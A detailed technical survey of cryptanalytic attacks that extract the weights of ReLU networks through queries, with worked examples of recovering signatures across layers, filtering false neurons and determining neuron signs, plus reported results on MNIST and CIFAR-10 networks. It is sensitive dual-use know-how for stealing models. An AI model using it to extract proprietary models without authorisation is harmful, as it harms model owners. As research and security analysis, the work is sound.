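On these networks, Carlini and colleagues' attack used two to two and a half times as many queries as Jagielski's, so the improvement did not come from using fewer queries. Carlini and colleagues advertise 100 times fewer queries than earlier work, and Abad and colleagues repeat this as a comparison with Jagielski's attack. The saving holds for networks with two hidden layers, where the comparison is with Rolnick and Körding's method. For one hidden layer there was little left to save, because the number of queries in Jagielski's attack already grew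 only in proportion to the number of weights. Jagielski and colleagues argue that no attack can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because one hidden layer is the easiest case and research has moved on to deeper networks. Attacks that use raw outputs have since worked on networks with eight hidden layers. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* reports an attack that uses only labels and works on a network with six hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

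### Removing the recovered layer

Once the attacker has the signatures, biases and signs of the first layer, they can easily compute its outputs for any input. If the network has only one hidden layer, the rest of it is an affine map from those outputs to the final output, and the attacker can recover that map by solving a system of linear equations. Jagielski and colleagues reused the critical points they had already queried, so this step required no new queries.

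In the example, suppose the attacker has scaled the first neuron to ReLU(x₁ − x₂/3 + 1/3) and the second to ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4). At (−2, 0) both are inactive and the network returns 0, so the output bias is 0. At (0, 0) only the first neuron is active. It gives 1/3 and the network returns 2, so its output weight is 6. At (0, 3) only the second neuron is active. It gives 2 and the network returns −2, so its output weight is −1. The first output weight is 6 instead of the original 2, which compensates for the attacker dividing the first neuron's weights by 3. The attacker therefore doesn't need to find the unknown scaling factors separately.

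If more hidden layers follow, the attacker recovers the next one from a new set of critical points. The second difference at such a point is ε·c·|a·(ΓΔ)|, where Γ is the local linear map of the recovered layer. The attacker still chooses Δ, but the neuron's inputs change in the direction ΓΔ, which usually changes several of them at once and never changes those that come from inactive neurons.

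## Recovering deeper layers

In deeper layers, the attacker can no longer change a neuron's inputs one at a time, so they have to find the weights by solving a system of equations. The 2020 attack did this successfully in small, shallow networks. In layers further from the input, its method gives wrong answers for two reasons, and the first attack to recover eight hidden layers had to address both.

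### One linear system per critical point

At a critical point, the attacker takes steps in random directions Δ₀, Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, measures the second difference for each, and divides them all by the one for Δ₀. A further step along Δ₀ + Δₘ shows whether the two contributions have the same sign, just as in the first layer. Each direction then gives one linear equation,

(ΓΔₘ)·w = yₘ.

Here yₘ is the measured ratio with its sign, and the attacker can compute ΓΔₘ from the earlier layers. The unknown w is the neuron's weight vector up to a factor.

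The second-layer neuron from the background section, which adds the two hidden outputs and subtracts 3, has a critical point at (1, 2), where both hidden neurons are active. A step along x₁ changes the hidden outputs in the proportion (3, 1), and a step along x₂ changes them in the proportion (−1, 2). The attacker measures 4 and 1 for these steps, up to a common factor. Solving 3w₁ + w₂ = 4 and −w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 gives the correct weights, (1, 1).

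The same neuron has another critical point at (1, 1), but the second hidden neuron is inactive there. The equations become 3w₁ = 3 and −w₁ = −1. Both give w₁ = 1, but w₂ no longer appears in them. The attacker gets a partial signature, (1, –), and no further measurement near this point can determine w₂.

Most critical points are like this because, on average, about half of the previous layer is inactive. If each neuron in that layer were active half the time, independently of the others, one critical point in 256 would reveal all of a neuron's incoming weights when the previous layer has width 8. If the previous layer had width 256, the attacker would never find such a point.

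In principle, each system needs only as many directions as the previous layer has neurons, however many pixels the image has. Actual attacks use far more queries than that. Liu and colleagues used about 6,500 per point on the second layer of their 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network, including the queries used to find the points.

### Merging partial signatures

Different critical points of the same neuron hide different weights, so the attacker can combine measurements from several points. Suppose a neuron receives five outputs from the previous layer, with the weights in the first row below. Neurons 1, 2 and 4 of that layer are active at point A, and neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5 are active at point B. Each measurement is scaled by its own unknown factor.

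| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | −1 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Measured at A | 1 | −0.5 | – | 1.5 | – |
| Measured at B | −4 | 2 | −8 | – | 4 |
| B divided by −4 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | – | −1 |
| A and B merged | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |

A and B both have values for the first two entries. Dividing B's values by A's gives −4 in both positions, so the two vectors probably come from the same neuron. The attacker rescales B and combines it with A to fill in the missing entries, which gives the true weights divided by 2. No single input has to activate all five neurons.

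A point C from another neuron might give (1, 3, –, 2, –). Its ratios to A in the first two entries are 1 and −6, so the attacker does not group the two points together. One shared entry is enough to rescale a vector, but it can't show whether two points belong to the same neuron, because any two nonzero numbers are proportional. The more entries two vectors share, the less likely they are to agree by chance.

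Rounding errors make the ratios differ slightly from entry to entry. Carlini and colleagues take the median ratio as the scale factor between two vectors and the standard deviation as its error. If going through a third vector gives a smaller total error, they use that route instead.

### Following a hyperplane around its bends

Some entries may still be missing after many merges. This happens when a neuron in the previous layer is inactive at every critical point the random search has found for the target neuron. The attacker then starts from one of these points and moves along the target's critical hyperplane until the inactive neuron turns on.

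In the running example, the attacker starts at (1, 1), where the second hidden neuron is inactive, and moves along the target's boundary to its kink at (8/7, 10/7). The attacker knows the first layer, so can calculate the position of the kink without any queries. The attacker then finds the missing weight by measuring at (1, 2), which lies on the new piece beyond the kink.

The attacker has to search for the direction of the new piece. Carlini and colleagues draw a small square around the corner and look for critical points along its sides. Two boundaries cross the square, the known neuron's and the target's, so there should be four critical points. They double the square's size until more appear, which means that another neuron's boundary has entered it. They then continue from the target's critical point on the largest square. Rounding errors can also push the attacker off the hyperplane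 on the way to the corner. To correct for this, they stop partway, search a short segment across the hyperplane, and adjust the direction.

With 784 inputs, a flat piece of hyperplane has 783 dimensions, and a random walk on it would rarely reach the neuron the attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues try 1,000 random directions on the recovered part of the network and pick the one that brings the missing neuron closest to switching. They report that choosing the direction carefully reduces the number of queries by several orders of magnitude.

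### Where the 2020 method stalled

In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), Foerster, Mullins and colleagues combined this procedure and the 2023 method for finding signs in one program. Signature recovery took almost all of the running time, although most researchers had until then regarded finding the signs as the bottleneck.

The table gives some of their average times for single layers. MNIST is the standard dataset of handwritten digits, and the "random" network was trained on randomly generated data, like the deeper networks in the 2020 experiments.

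| Network | Training data | Layer | Signatures | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-64-64-1 | random | 2 | 135 s | 7.2 s |
| 784-64-64-1 | MNIST | 2 | 4,650 s | 6.9 s |
| 784-16-16-1 | MNIST | 2 | 19 s | 0.7 s |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | MNIST | 2 | 470 s | 0.7 s |
| 784-16⁽³⁾-1 | MNIST | 3 | 69,000 s | 0.5 s |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | MNIST | 4 | unfinished after 36 hours | – |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | MNIST | 8 | unfinished after 36 hours | – |

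When the experimenters stopped the last two runs, they had recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in layer 4 and none in layer 8.

The MNIST network of width 64 took 34 times as long as the random one. Foerster and colleagues point out that the weights of trained networks cluster more closely around zero and that many of their neurons are rarely active, which makes it hard to find inputs that switch them. But the gap depends heavily on the random seed used in training. A second MNIST network of the same shape, trained from a different seed, took 496 seconds, less than four times as long as the random one.

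The attack's random seed also affects its running time and accuracy. On layer 2 of one 784-16⁽³⁾-1 network, three runs took more than 1,000 seconds each and got 4, 5 and 10 neurons wrong. A fourth run took 54 seconds and got none wrong. The time taken by a single run is therefore weak evidence that a network is hard to attack.

The sign step now takes little compute, but the signs must still be correct. Solving the linear systems requires knowing which earlier neurons are active, and Foerster and colleagues found that one wrong sign in a layer makes signature recovery fail in the next.

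They attributed the trouble in deeper layers to the difficulty of finding enough critical points to activate every neuron of the previous layer. If this were the only problem, a longer run would eventually have finished layer 4. Liu and colleagues showed that the method was also computing wrong signatures at most points in layer 4.

### Too few independent directions

A linear system has a unique solution only if it contains enough independent equations. Suppose three neurons are active in the previous layer, but only two in the layer before that. The attacker can change the three outputs only through those two neurons, so the outputs can vary in just two independent directions. This gives the attacker two independent equations, which aren't enough to determine three weights.

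For example, let the true weights be (3, 1, 1), and suppose the attacker can change the three outputs only along (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and combinations of these. The measurements along these two directions are 4 and 2. Every vector of the form (4 − t, 2 − t, t) fits them, and further steps at the same point add no information. A standard least-squares solver returns the shortest of these vectors, (2, 0, 2), which is wrong. At another critical point of the same neuron, the solver will usually return a different wrong vector, so the vectors from the two points won't match.

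The number of independent directions is the rank of Γ, which can't exceed the number of active neurons in any earlier layer. Each additional layer can lower this limit, so rank deficiency becomes more common with depth. It doesn't affect the second layer if the network has at least as many inputs as first-layer neurons. Networks that narrow from layer to layer are also less affected, because the previous layer seldom has more active neurons than the layers before it. This may be why the 2020 attack worked on its 40-20-10-10-1 network.

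Liu and colleagues solve the problem by combining the solutions from two points. Suppose that at a second critical point of the same neuron, the possible changes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give measurements of 8 and 2. The vectors that fit are (8 − s, s, 2). Up to a factor, only (3, 1, 1) belongs to both families. It is the first family's vector for t = 1 and half the second family's vector for s = 2.

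This finds the weights if the attacker already knows that both points belong to the same neuron, but it can't confirm that they do. There are three unknowns, namely t, s and the ratio between the two scale factors, and three equations, one for each entry. Points from two different neurons would almost always have a solution too. Liu and colleagues therefore merge two points only if the number of previous-layer neurons active at both is greater than

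1 + k + m,

where k and m are the numbers of free parameters at the two points. In the example this sum is 3, so the points would have to share at least four active neurons. With random numbers, a system that has more equations than unknowns almost never has a solution, so finding one is good evidence that the points belong together. Abad and colleagues use the same idea with several outputs. They treat the solutions at each point as a linear subspace and look for a single line that two subspaces share.

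On layer 4 of the 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network, only about 6% of the layer's critical points gave a unique solution before this repair, and the share was even lower in deeper layers. Intersecting the solution spaces made at least 90% of the target layer's points usable. The 6% is far below the roughly 44% expected if every neuron were active half the time, independently of the others. An early layer in the trained network probably had very few active neurons at most of these points.

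Intersecting three solution spaces at a time would make still more points usable. Liu and colleagues use only pairs because larger combinations would slow the attack considerably.

### False neurons from deeper layers

The 2020 attack accepts any signature that appears at more than one critical point, on the assumption that critical points of deeper neurons give inconsistent results. This assumption is reasonable if the two points lie in regions with different active neurons.

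However, two points in the same region do match. The second-layer neuron also has a critical point at (0.8, 2.8), where both hidden neurons are active, as they are at (1, 2). An attacker working on the first layer would measure (4, 1) at both points and calculate a bias of −6 from each. The result looks like a first-layer neuron that switches along the line 4x₁ + x₂ = 6, though the network has no such neuron.

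The same thing can happen at any depth. If the same neurons are active at both points in every layer from the target layer to the one just before the deeper neuron, these layers act as the same linear map at both. The deeper neuron then behaves like a neuron in the target layer whose weights are a mixture of the real neurons' weights. Keeping the largest groups of matching points, one for each neuron in the layer, therefore works in shallow networks but not in deep, narrow ones.

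The false neuron in the example can be detected by checking further along its line. The line passes through (2, −2), but the network's output doesn't bend there, because the real boundary changed direction at (8/7, 10/7). Liu and colleagues apply this test to every critical point. They calculate 100 places where its supposed hyperplane meets the boundaries of neurons they have already recovered, and check on the real network whether the point's own boundary passes through them. One failure means that the boundary bent at a neuron they haven't recovered yet, so the point belongs to a deeper layer. A point that passes may still belong to a deeper layer, since its boundary may not bend at any of the places checked.

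The test removes many deeper points but leaves some false groups. After intersecting the solution spaces, Liu and colleagues therefore filter the groups as well:

- They discard groups smaller than a tenth of the largest one.
- They count how many points that failed the test match a group, and divide this number by the group's size. If the ratio is above 0.1 for networks of width 8, or 0.2 for width 16, they discard the group.
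- If the ratio is lower but not zero, they discard the group when at least half of its entries are missing.

These rules can discard a real neuron. If only one neuron of the target layer is active at a deeper critical point, as at (1, 1) in the running example, the measurement there gives that neuron's true signature, so the deeper point counts against a correct group. Liu and colleagues encountered two such neurons in their experiments and describe an additional check for them. On layer 4 of the 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network, the filters left only real neurons, and the one neuron still missing was always off.

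This problem is much less common in wide networks. More neurons per layer divide the input space into smaller regions, so two points of a deeper neuron rarely have the same neurons active in between. Liu and colleagues tested layer 4 of a 784-256⁽¹⁶⁾-1 network with 100,000 critical points and found 189 groups of more than two points. Only three were false, with 3, 3 and 4 points. Requiring at least five points per group would have removed all three, but also nine genuine groups.

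Computing time is the difficulty in wide networks, because the attacker must compare the solution spaces of a very large number of points. Only about 12% of the 100,000 points belonged to layer 4. Liu and colleagues noticed that weights measured at deeper points vary more, since each is a sum over many paths through the network. Discarding the vectors with the highest variance raised layer 4's share to as much as 26.5% and required no extra queries. They estimate that this makes the comparisons at least five times faster, but their hardware was too limited for them to measure the gain.

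The same false groups appear when the attacker sees only labels, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* describes ways to handle them in that setting.

### Eight hidden layers from end to end

In the easier of their two tests, Liu and colleagues attacked each layer separately and assumed perfect knowledge of all the earlier ones. On a 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 network, the architecture on which Foerster and colleagues had stalled, layer 4 took 40 minutes and layer 8 just under four hours. They recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every layer from the fourth on. A weight is effective if the neurons at both its ends are active together somewhere in the search region. Otherwise, it can't influence the output there.

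In the end-to-end test, the attack started with no known weights and had to recover each layer using its own results for the earlier layers. The table shows the percentage of effective weights it recovered.

| Hidden layer | 3072-8⁽⁸⁾-10, CIFAR-10 | 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1, MNIST | 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 91.7 | 100 | 99.6 |
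| 5 | 92.9 | 85.4 | 91.6 |
| 6 | 90.5 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| 7 | 94.9 | 86.3 | 76.4 |
| 8 | 93.0 | 92.9 | not reached |

For the two networks of width 8, the attack recovered 99.9% and 99.7% of all effective weights. These totals make the attack look better than it is, because most of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In the MNIST network, the first layer holds 6,272 of the 6,728 weights. The missing weights affect the output on about a quarter of the search region. Elsewhere in that region, the copy's relative error was at most 0.00003 for the MNIST network and 0.00036 for the CIFAR-10 network.

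On the network of width 16, the end-to-end attack failed at layer 7. It found only 12 of the 16 signatures there, and these were too imprecise for the sign step, so it couldn't go on to layer 8. At width 16, the abstract's claim that the attack "extracts consistently at least eight layers" is true only if the earlier layers are supplied. The same attack succeeded on layers 7 and 8 when it was given perfect earlier layers, so the failure must come from errors and gaps in the earlier layers it had recovered itself. Liu and colleagues name floating-point errors as the main obstacle to recovering deeper layers end to end.

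Signature recovery for the MNIST network of width 8 took 1 hour and 43 minutes on a desktop processor, and finding the signs took four minutes. Foerster and colleagues also report that signature recovery takes most of the time. The query counts were much closer, at about 180 million for the signatures and 110 million for the signs, so an attacker who pays per query still has reason to care about the sign step.

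More searching would have recovered some of the missing weights. When Liu and colleagues attacked the layers separately and doubled the critical points per layer from 3,000 to 6,000, the number of these weights fell from 11 to 5 at width 8 and from 25 to 7 at width 16. Eight other weights in the width-8 network stayed missing because no critical point can reveal them.

Some weights can't be recovered by measuring a neuron at its critical points. Suppose a neuron in a network with one input x computes z = x − 1 + w·ReLU(x − 2) for positive x. If w is 1, z is zero only at x = 1, where the ReLU term is inactive. Measuring the neuron there gives no information about w, although w affects the output whenever x is greater than 2. One such weight in layer 7 of the MNIST network was in use on 11% of the search region and caused most of that layer's loss. Weights like this limit any attack that measures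 a neuron only at its own critical points, including the label-only attack.

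## Determining each neuron's sign

Before moving to the next layer, the attacker must determine which side of its critical hyperplane each neuron is active on. Negating the weight vector and the bias together corrects a wrong sign, as *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* points out. The methods below all use numerical outputs. Attackers who see only labels need different methods, such as those of Tang and colleagues and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*.

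### How one wrong sign spoils the next layer

If the attacker gets a neuron's sign wrong, they mistake its on and off states for each other and set up the wrong equations for the next layer. This is why Foerster and colleagues saw signature recovery fail in that layer after a single wrong sign.

In the running example, the second-layer neuron that adds the two hidden outputs and subtracts 3 gave the equations 3w₁ + w₂ = 4 and −w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 at its critical point (1, 2). An attacker with the wrong sign for the first hidden neuron would believe it is inactive there, so w₁ would disappear and leave w₂ = 4 and 2w₂ = 1, which contradict each other. A least-squares solver would still return w₂ = 1.2, but with a large leftover error. At (1, 1), where only the first hidden neuron is active, the attacker would believe that the whole layer is off and could not explain why the output bends.

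Comparing a copy's labels with the original network's may not reveal wrong signs. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid attack that first recovers weights using privileged access to the original's gradients, hidden activations and parameters, then learns from its predicted labels. When they stopped the sign search from using the original's weights, the signs became less accurate, but the copy's predictions still agreed closely with the original's.

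### Moving one neuron at a time

The simplest test, from Carlini and colleagues, starts at a critical point of the neuron. The attacker looks for an input change that alters this neuron's value without affecting any other neuron in the layer. Moving the input in one direction turns the neuron on and changes the output, while moving it in the opposite direction leaves the output the same because the ReLU stays at zero.

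At (1, 4) in the running example, the first neuron's value is 0, the second's is 5 and the output is −5. A step of 0.01·(2, −1) raises the first neuron's value to 0.07, leaves the second's at 5 and raises the output to −4.86. The opposite step leaves the output at −5. The first neuron is therefore active on the side that the direction (2, −1) points to, where 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 is positive, so (3, −1) has the right sign, not (−3, 1).

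For this to work with every neuron, the attacker needs at least as many independent directions as the layer has neurons. The first layer usually meets this condition if it has no more neurons than the network has inputs. In deeper layers, ReLUs switch off about half of each layer's neurons, so each layer would have to be roughly half the size of the one before. Even in a shrinking network, the required input may not exist, because the previous layer cannot output negative values. The attacker can check whether it exists without any queries, by trying to calculate it from the layers already recovered.

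Canales-Martínez and colleagues call this approach Freeze and describe a version that doesn't need a critical point. At any input, a step that changes only one neuron's pre-activation leaves the output unchanged if that neuron is inactive there. The attacker still has to solve a separate system of equations for each neuron.

### Trying every combination

For networks that do not shrink enough, Carlini and colleagues tried all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for a layer's n neurons and tested each combination on the next layer. A next-layer neuron's value is zero at each of its critical points, so the current layer's outputs h satisfy the same equation, w·h + b = 0, at all of them. If the attacker computes h with a wrong sign, the points normally no longer fit a single equation.

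With two hidden neurons, the test is whether the points lie on one line. The table uses three critical points of the second-layer neuron.

| Signs tried | Outputs at (1, 1) | Outputs at (1, 2) | Outputs at (0, 3.5) | On one line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both correct | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | yes |
| first flipped | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (2.5, 3) | no |
| second flipped | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
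| both flipped | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (2.5, 0) | no |

If the first hidden neuron had been active at all the chosen points, flipping its sign would have set its output to zero at each of them, and the points would have lain on a line even with the wrong sign. The attacker therefore has to follow the next-layer neuron's boundary around its bends until every neuron in the layer has been both active and inactive at least once.

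The number of queries grows in proportion to the layer's width, but each additional neuron doubles the computation. A layer of 10 neurons has 1,024 sign combinations, and one of 30 has about a billion. The last hidden layer has no hidden layer after it, so the attacker instead checks whether an affine map from h to the network's output fits at more than n inputs. This doesn't reduce the number of combinations.

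### Solving for a whole layer at once

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with three methods for different parts of the network. The first, SOE ("system of equations"), needs as many independent directions as Freeze does, but finds all the signs in a layer at once.

The attacker takes small steps around a chosen input. For each step, they use the recovered vectors to calculate how much each neuron's value changes, and they measure how much the output changes. They then solve for the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on, one per neuron, which describe how strongly the output depends on each neuron. An inactive neuron has a coefficient of zero, so the attacker can tell which neurons are off at this input and compare this with the prediction from the recovered vectors.

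Suppose the attacker has recovered the first neuron of the example as (1, −1/3) with bias 1/3, and the second, with the wrong sign, as (−1, −2) with bias 4. At the origin, the output changes by 6 per unit step along x₁ and by −2 per unit step along x₂. The equations are

c₁ − c₂ = 6 and −c₁/3 − 2c₂ = −2,

and the solution is c₁ = 6 and c₂ = 0. The second neuron is therefore inactive at the origin. But the recovered vector gives it a value of 4 there, which would make it active, so the attacker has to flip it. The first neuron has a value of 1/3 and a nonzero coefficient, so its sign is right. The unknown scale of each vector doesn't matter, because it never turns a zero coefficient into a nonzero one.

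In a deeper network, a coefficient can also be zero because later layers block every path from an active neuron to the output, so repeating the test at a second input is worthwhile. Conversely, rounding can make a coefficient that should be zero come out small but nonzero. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore treat coefficients below a small threshold as zero, but they expect the two cases to be harder to tell apart in much deeper networks.

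The method takes n + 1 queries and no critical points for a layer of n neurons. It usually works for the first two layers of a network that doesn't expand, because the attacker can find an input at which every first-layer neuron is active and no direction is lost. It fails abruptly from the third layer on. Across 10,000 random inputs to a CIFAR-10 network with 256 neurons per layer, an average of about 80 independent directions remained after the second hidden layer, so the attacker would have about 80 equations for the third layer's 256 unknowns. From the fourth layer on, the number of directions stayed at 68.

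### The neuron wiggle

The neuron wiggle works with fewer directions because the other neurons' values no longer have to stay constant, as long as the target neuron's value changes much more than theirs.

A step of a given length changes a neuron's value most when it is parallel to the neuron's weight vector. The attacker knows this direction, up to sign, from the signature. They step both ways along it from a critical point of the neuron and compare how much the output changes. The change should be larger on the active side.

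At (1, 4), a step of 0.01·(3, −1) raises the first neuron's value by 0.1 and the second's by 0.01. The output weights are 2 and −1, so the output changes by 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. The opposite step turns the first neuron off, so the output changes by 0.01, all from the second neuron. The first neuron is therefore active in the direction of (3, −1), which matches the earlier answer.

In deeper layers, the attacker may not be able to move the layer's inputs in exactly this direction, so they project the signature onto the available directions and calculate an input change that produces the projected signature. Each critical point requires three queries, one at the point and one on either side. Because the method needs only the target neuron's signature, Shen and colleagues chose it for the version of their attack that works directly from signatures.

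### When other neurons drown the signal

The signal s is the target neuron's contribution to the output change, and the noise n is the combined contribution of all other active neurons. The output changes by s + n on the target neuron's active side and by −n on the other. If s and n have the same sign, the change is always larger in magnitude on the active side, so the attacker gets the right answer. If they have opposite signs, the answer is right only if s is more than twice as large as n in magnitude.

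The test can come close to failing, as it does for the second neuron of the example at its critical point (2, 1), where the first neuron is active. A step of 0.01·(1, 2) gives a signal of −0.05 and noise of 0.02, so the output changes by −0.03 on the active side and by −0.02 on the inactive side. The attacker chooses the right sign, but only narrowly. If the first neuron's output weight were 3 instead of 2, the noise would be 0.03, the two changes would be −0.02 and −0.03, and the attacker would choose the wrong sign.

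Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore repeat the test at many critical points of the same neuron and take a majority vote. In a deep network, both the signal and the noise vary between these points because different neurons are active in the later layers. If the noise is as likely to reinforce the signal as to oppose it, the test is right at the roughly half of the points where the noise reinforces the signal, and at some of the others, so a vote over enough points should give the correct sign. Having several outputs also helps, because the attacker compares the lengths of the two vectors of output changes, and every output is less likely to be misleading at once.

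They also estimated the strength of the noise for random weight vectors of length one. In a layer with n inputs and n neurons, if the attacker can move the inputs in any direction, a step of length one changes the target's value by 1 and every other neuron's by about 1/√n. Together, the other changes are about as large as the target's. If only d directions are available, the target's change drops to about √(d/n), while the other neurons' changes stay about the same size. With 68 directions and 256 neurons, the target's change is roughly 0.5, so the signal weakens gradually instead of disappearing.

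The same paper argues that the wiggle should work better in wider layers, because random vectors are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. But by its own estimate, the combined noise doesn't shrink, because more neurons contribute to it. A more convincing argument is that in narrow layers, a few neurons can happen to be nearly parallel to the target, and the result then depends on those few. The paper lists small layers as a weak point of the method, along with layers much wider than an earlier layer or the input.

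### The last hidden layer

Voting relies on later hidden layers to vary the noise from input to input, but no hidden layers follow the last one. The output weights are the same at every input, so a neuron with a small output weight has a weak signal everywhere.

In the altered example, where the first neuron's output weight is 3, the second neuron's critical points lie on the line x₂ = 2 − x₁/2. Points to the right of x₁ = 2/7, where the first neuron is active, all give the wrong sign, while points to the left, where there is no noise, all give the right one. In a large search region centered on the origin, the votes would split almost evenly, whether the attacker collected 200 points or 200,000.

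Canales-Martínez and colleagues turn the constant output weights to their advantage. The second difference at a critical point gives a neuron's output weight c, including its sign, without the attacker knowing which side is active. Let e be the neuron's value at some input according to the recovered vector. The neuron's true output is ReLU(e) if the recovered sign is right and ReLU(−e) if it is wrong. Since ReLU(e) = ReLU(−e) + e, its contribution to the network's output is

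c·(ReLU(−e) + s·e),

where s is 1 for a right sign and 0 for a wrong one. Everything here except s is known, so each query gives a linear equation for all the signs in the layer and the output bias b.

With the original output weight of 2 and the vectors (1, −1/3) and (1, 2), c is 6 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. The inputs (0, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 3) give

2s₁ + 4s₂ + b = 6,
−10s₁ + 6s₂ + b = −4,
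−4s₁ − 2s₂ + b = −6.

The only solution is s₁ = s₂ = 1 and b = 0, so both signs are right.

For a single output, the special method takes about 4n + 1 queries for a layer of n neurons, not counting the search for one critical point per neuron, which takes most of the time. On an artificial 784-128-1 network with one hidden layer, the special method took 18.6 seconds, while the system of equations took 6.8 seconds. The system of equations is therefore the better choice wherever enough directions are available, and the special method is for last hidden layers where they are not.

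### Signs of a network with 1.2 million weights

The main experiment of Canales-Martínez and colleagues used a 3072-256⁽⁸⁾-10 network that classified 52% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which is typical for a fully connected network. They supplied the signatures and looked only for the signs. They used the system of equations for layers 1 and 2, the wiggle with 200 critical points per neuron for layers 3 to 7, and the special method for layer 8. The system of equations took 16 seconds per layer, the wiggle took 234 seconds per neuron on average, and the special method took about three minutes.

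For comparison, the wiggle was also run on all eight layers. It chose the wrong sign for 10 of the 2,048 neurons, including 3 in the layers it was meant for. All 10 had votes close enough to put them among the least certain tenth of their layer, which the procedure sets aside to recheck.

The paper's headline time of 30 minutes on a 256-core computer is an estimate. It assumes that each neuron in a layer has its own core and takes the average of about four minutes, which comes to 32 minutes for eight layers. Using the faster methods in layers 1, 2 and 8 would reduce this to about 23 minutes. But a layer isn't finished until its slowest neuron is, and in layer 7 one neuron took 684 seconds. The five layers in the middle need over 80 hours of processor time, which is still far less than it would take to try all 2²⁵⁶ combinations of signs.

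The experiment doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that the new techniques extract all the parameters of such a network, because the experiment started from signatures that the 2020 method could not have recovered in the deeper layers.

### Neurons that more votes do not settle

Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected more critical points to correct the few wrong signs. Foerster and colleagues tested this on smaller networks and found that many neurons had low confidence, which additional points did not raise. Confidence here is the share of critical points that agree with the majority, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1. Foerster and colleagues recommended trying both signs for every neuron with confidence below 0.75.

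Confidence can stop rising even when the majority vote is reliable, because confidence is a percentage of votes and more votes only measure it more accurately. If 60% of a neuron's critical points give the right answer, its confidence will stay near 0.6, but the majority of 200 independent votes will be wrong less than 1% of the time. More votes don't help if half of the points or fewer give the right answer. The attacker then stays undecided or becomes more certain of the wrong sign.

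Two of the neurons assigned the wrong sign in layer 7 of the CIFAR-10 network received 105 and 113 of 200 votes for that sign. The first count is consistent with chance. If the votes were evenly balanced, a count as high as the second would occur only about 4% of the time, so more points might not have corrected that neuron's sign.

Trying every combination of signs for the uncertain neurons takes little compute in a narrow layer. Five uncertain neurons, for example, have 32 combinations. In the CIFAR-10 network, about a tenth of a layer was below a confidence of roughly 0.7 to 0.75. That is around 26 neurons, which have 67 million combinations. Trying them all may still be feasible, but the method remains exponential in the number of uncertain neurons.

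### Combining equations and votes

Liu and colleagues avoid this search by using the wiggle only for neurons where the vote is clear, and finding the other signs by solving the system of equations. They start at an input where the system has too few equations. Among the neurons that the wiggle classifies as inactive at this input, they set the coefficient of the most certain one to zero. They repeat this with the next most certain neuron until the unknowns no longer outnumber the independent equations. The solution then gives the signs of all the remaining neurons.

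Suppose that in the running example the attacker could step only along x₁ from the origin. The signatures (1, −1/3) and (1, 2) would then give the single equation c₁ + c₂ = 6, which has no unique solution. If the wiggle has already shown that the second neuron is inactive at the origin, c₂ is 0 and c₁ is 6, so the first neuron must be active.

The attacker needs an input where enough neurons are inactive. With 80 equations for 256 neurons, at least 176 must be inactive. Liu and colleagues report that they easily found suitable inputs for all their networks by running random points through the recovered layers, which requires no queries.

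They also get more equations by combining neighboring linear regions. The unknown coefficients depend only on which neurons are active in the target layer and after it, so they stay the same when the attacker moves to a region where only neurons in earlier layers have switched. The move makes new directions available, and the equations from both regions belong to one system. To find a suitable area, the attacker searches along a random line for the stretch with the most critical points from earlier layers and none from later ones, and explores around its midpoint.

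An attacker can look for the largest area of this kind (the extension strategy) or start from the input whose votes and number of directions are most favorable (the confidence strategy). The extension strategy should work best in deep layers, where fewer layers remain with neurons that could switch, and the confidence strategy in early layers.

The table compares the combined method, using the extension strategy, with the wiggle alone on the 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 network. The experimenters supplied the correct weights of all earlier layers.

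| Hidden layer | Correct signs, wiggle alone | Neurons with confidence below 0.75 | Correct signs, combined | Lowest confidence the combined method relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 5 | 8 of 8 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 5 of 8 | 5 | 8 of 8 | no votes needed |
| 5 | 6 of 8 | 4 | 8 of 8 | no votes needed |
| 6 | 8 of 8 | 4 | 8 of 8 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 8 of 8 | 3 | 8 of 8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 | 8 of 8 | no votes needed |

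In layers 3, 4 and 8, the wiggle was little more accurate than guessing. In the layers where the table shows no votes, the additional regions provided enough equations to determine every sign directly.

Voting also takes many queries. In the end-to-end attack on the same network, finding the signs took 20, 40 and 47 million queries in layers 3, 6 and 7, the layers where the combined method had relied on votes. Layers 4, 5 and 8 took between about 50,000 and 5.5 million.

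Liu and colleagues also returned to the large CIFAR-10 network, again with the earlier layers given. With the search capped at a million critical points, the wiggle alone chose 15 wrong signs. The combined method chose no wrong signs with either strategy. Here is the lowest confidence that each method had to rely on.

| Hidden layer | Wiggle alone | Confidence strategy | Extension strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
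| 2 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
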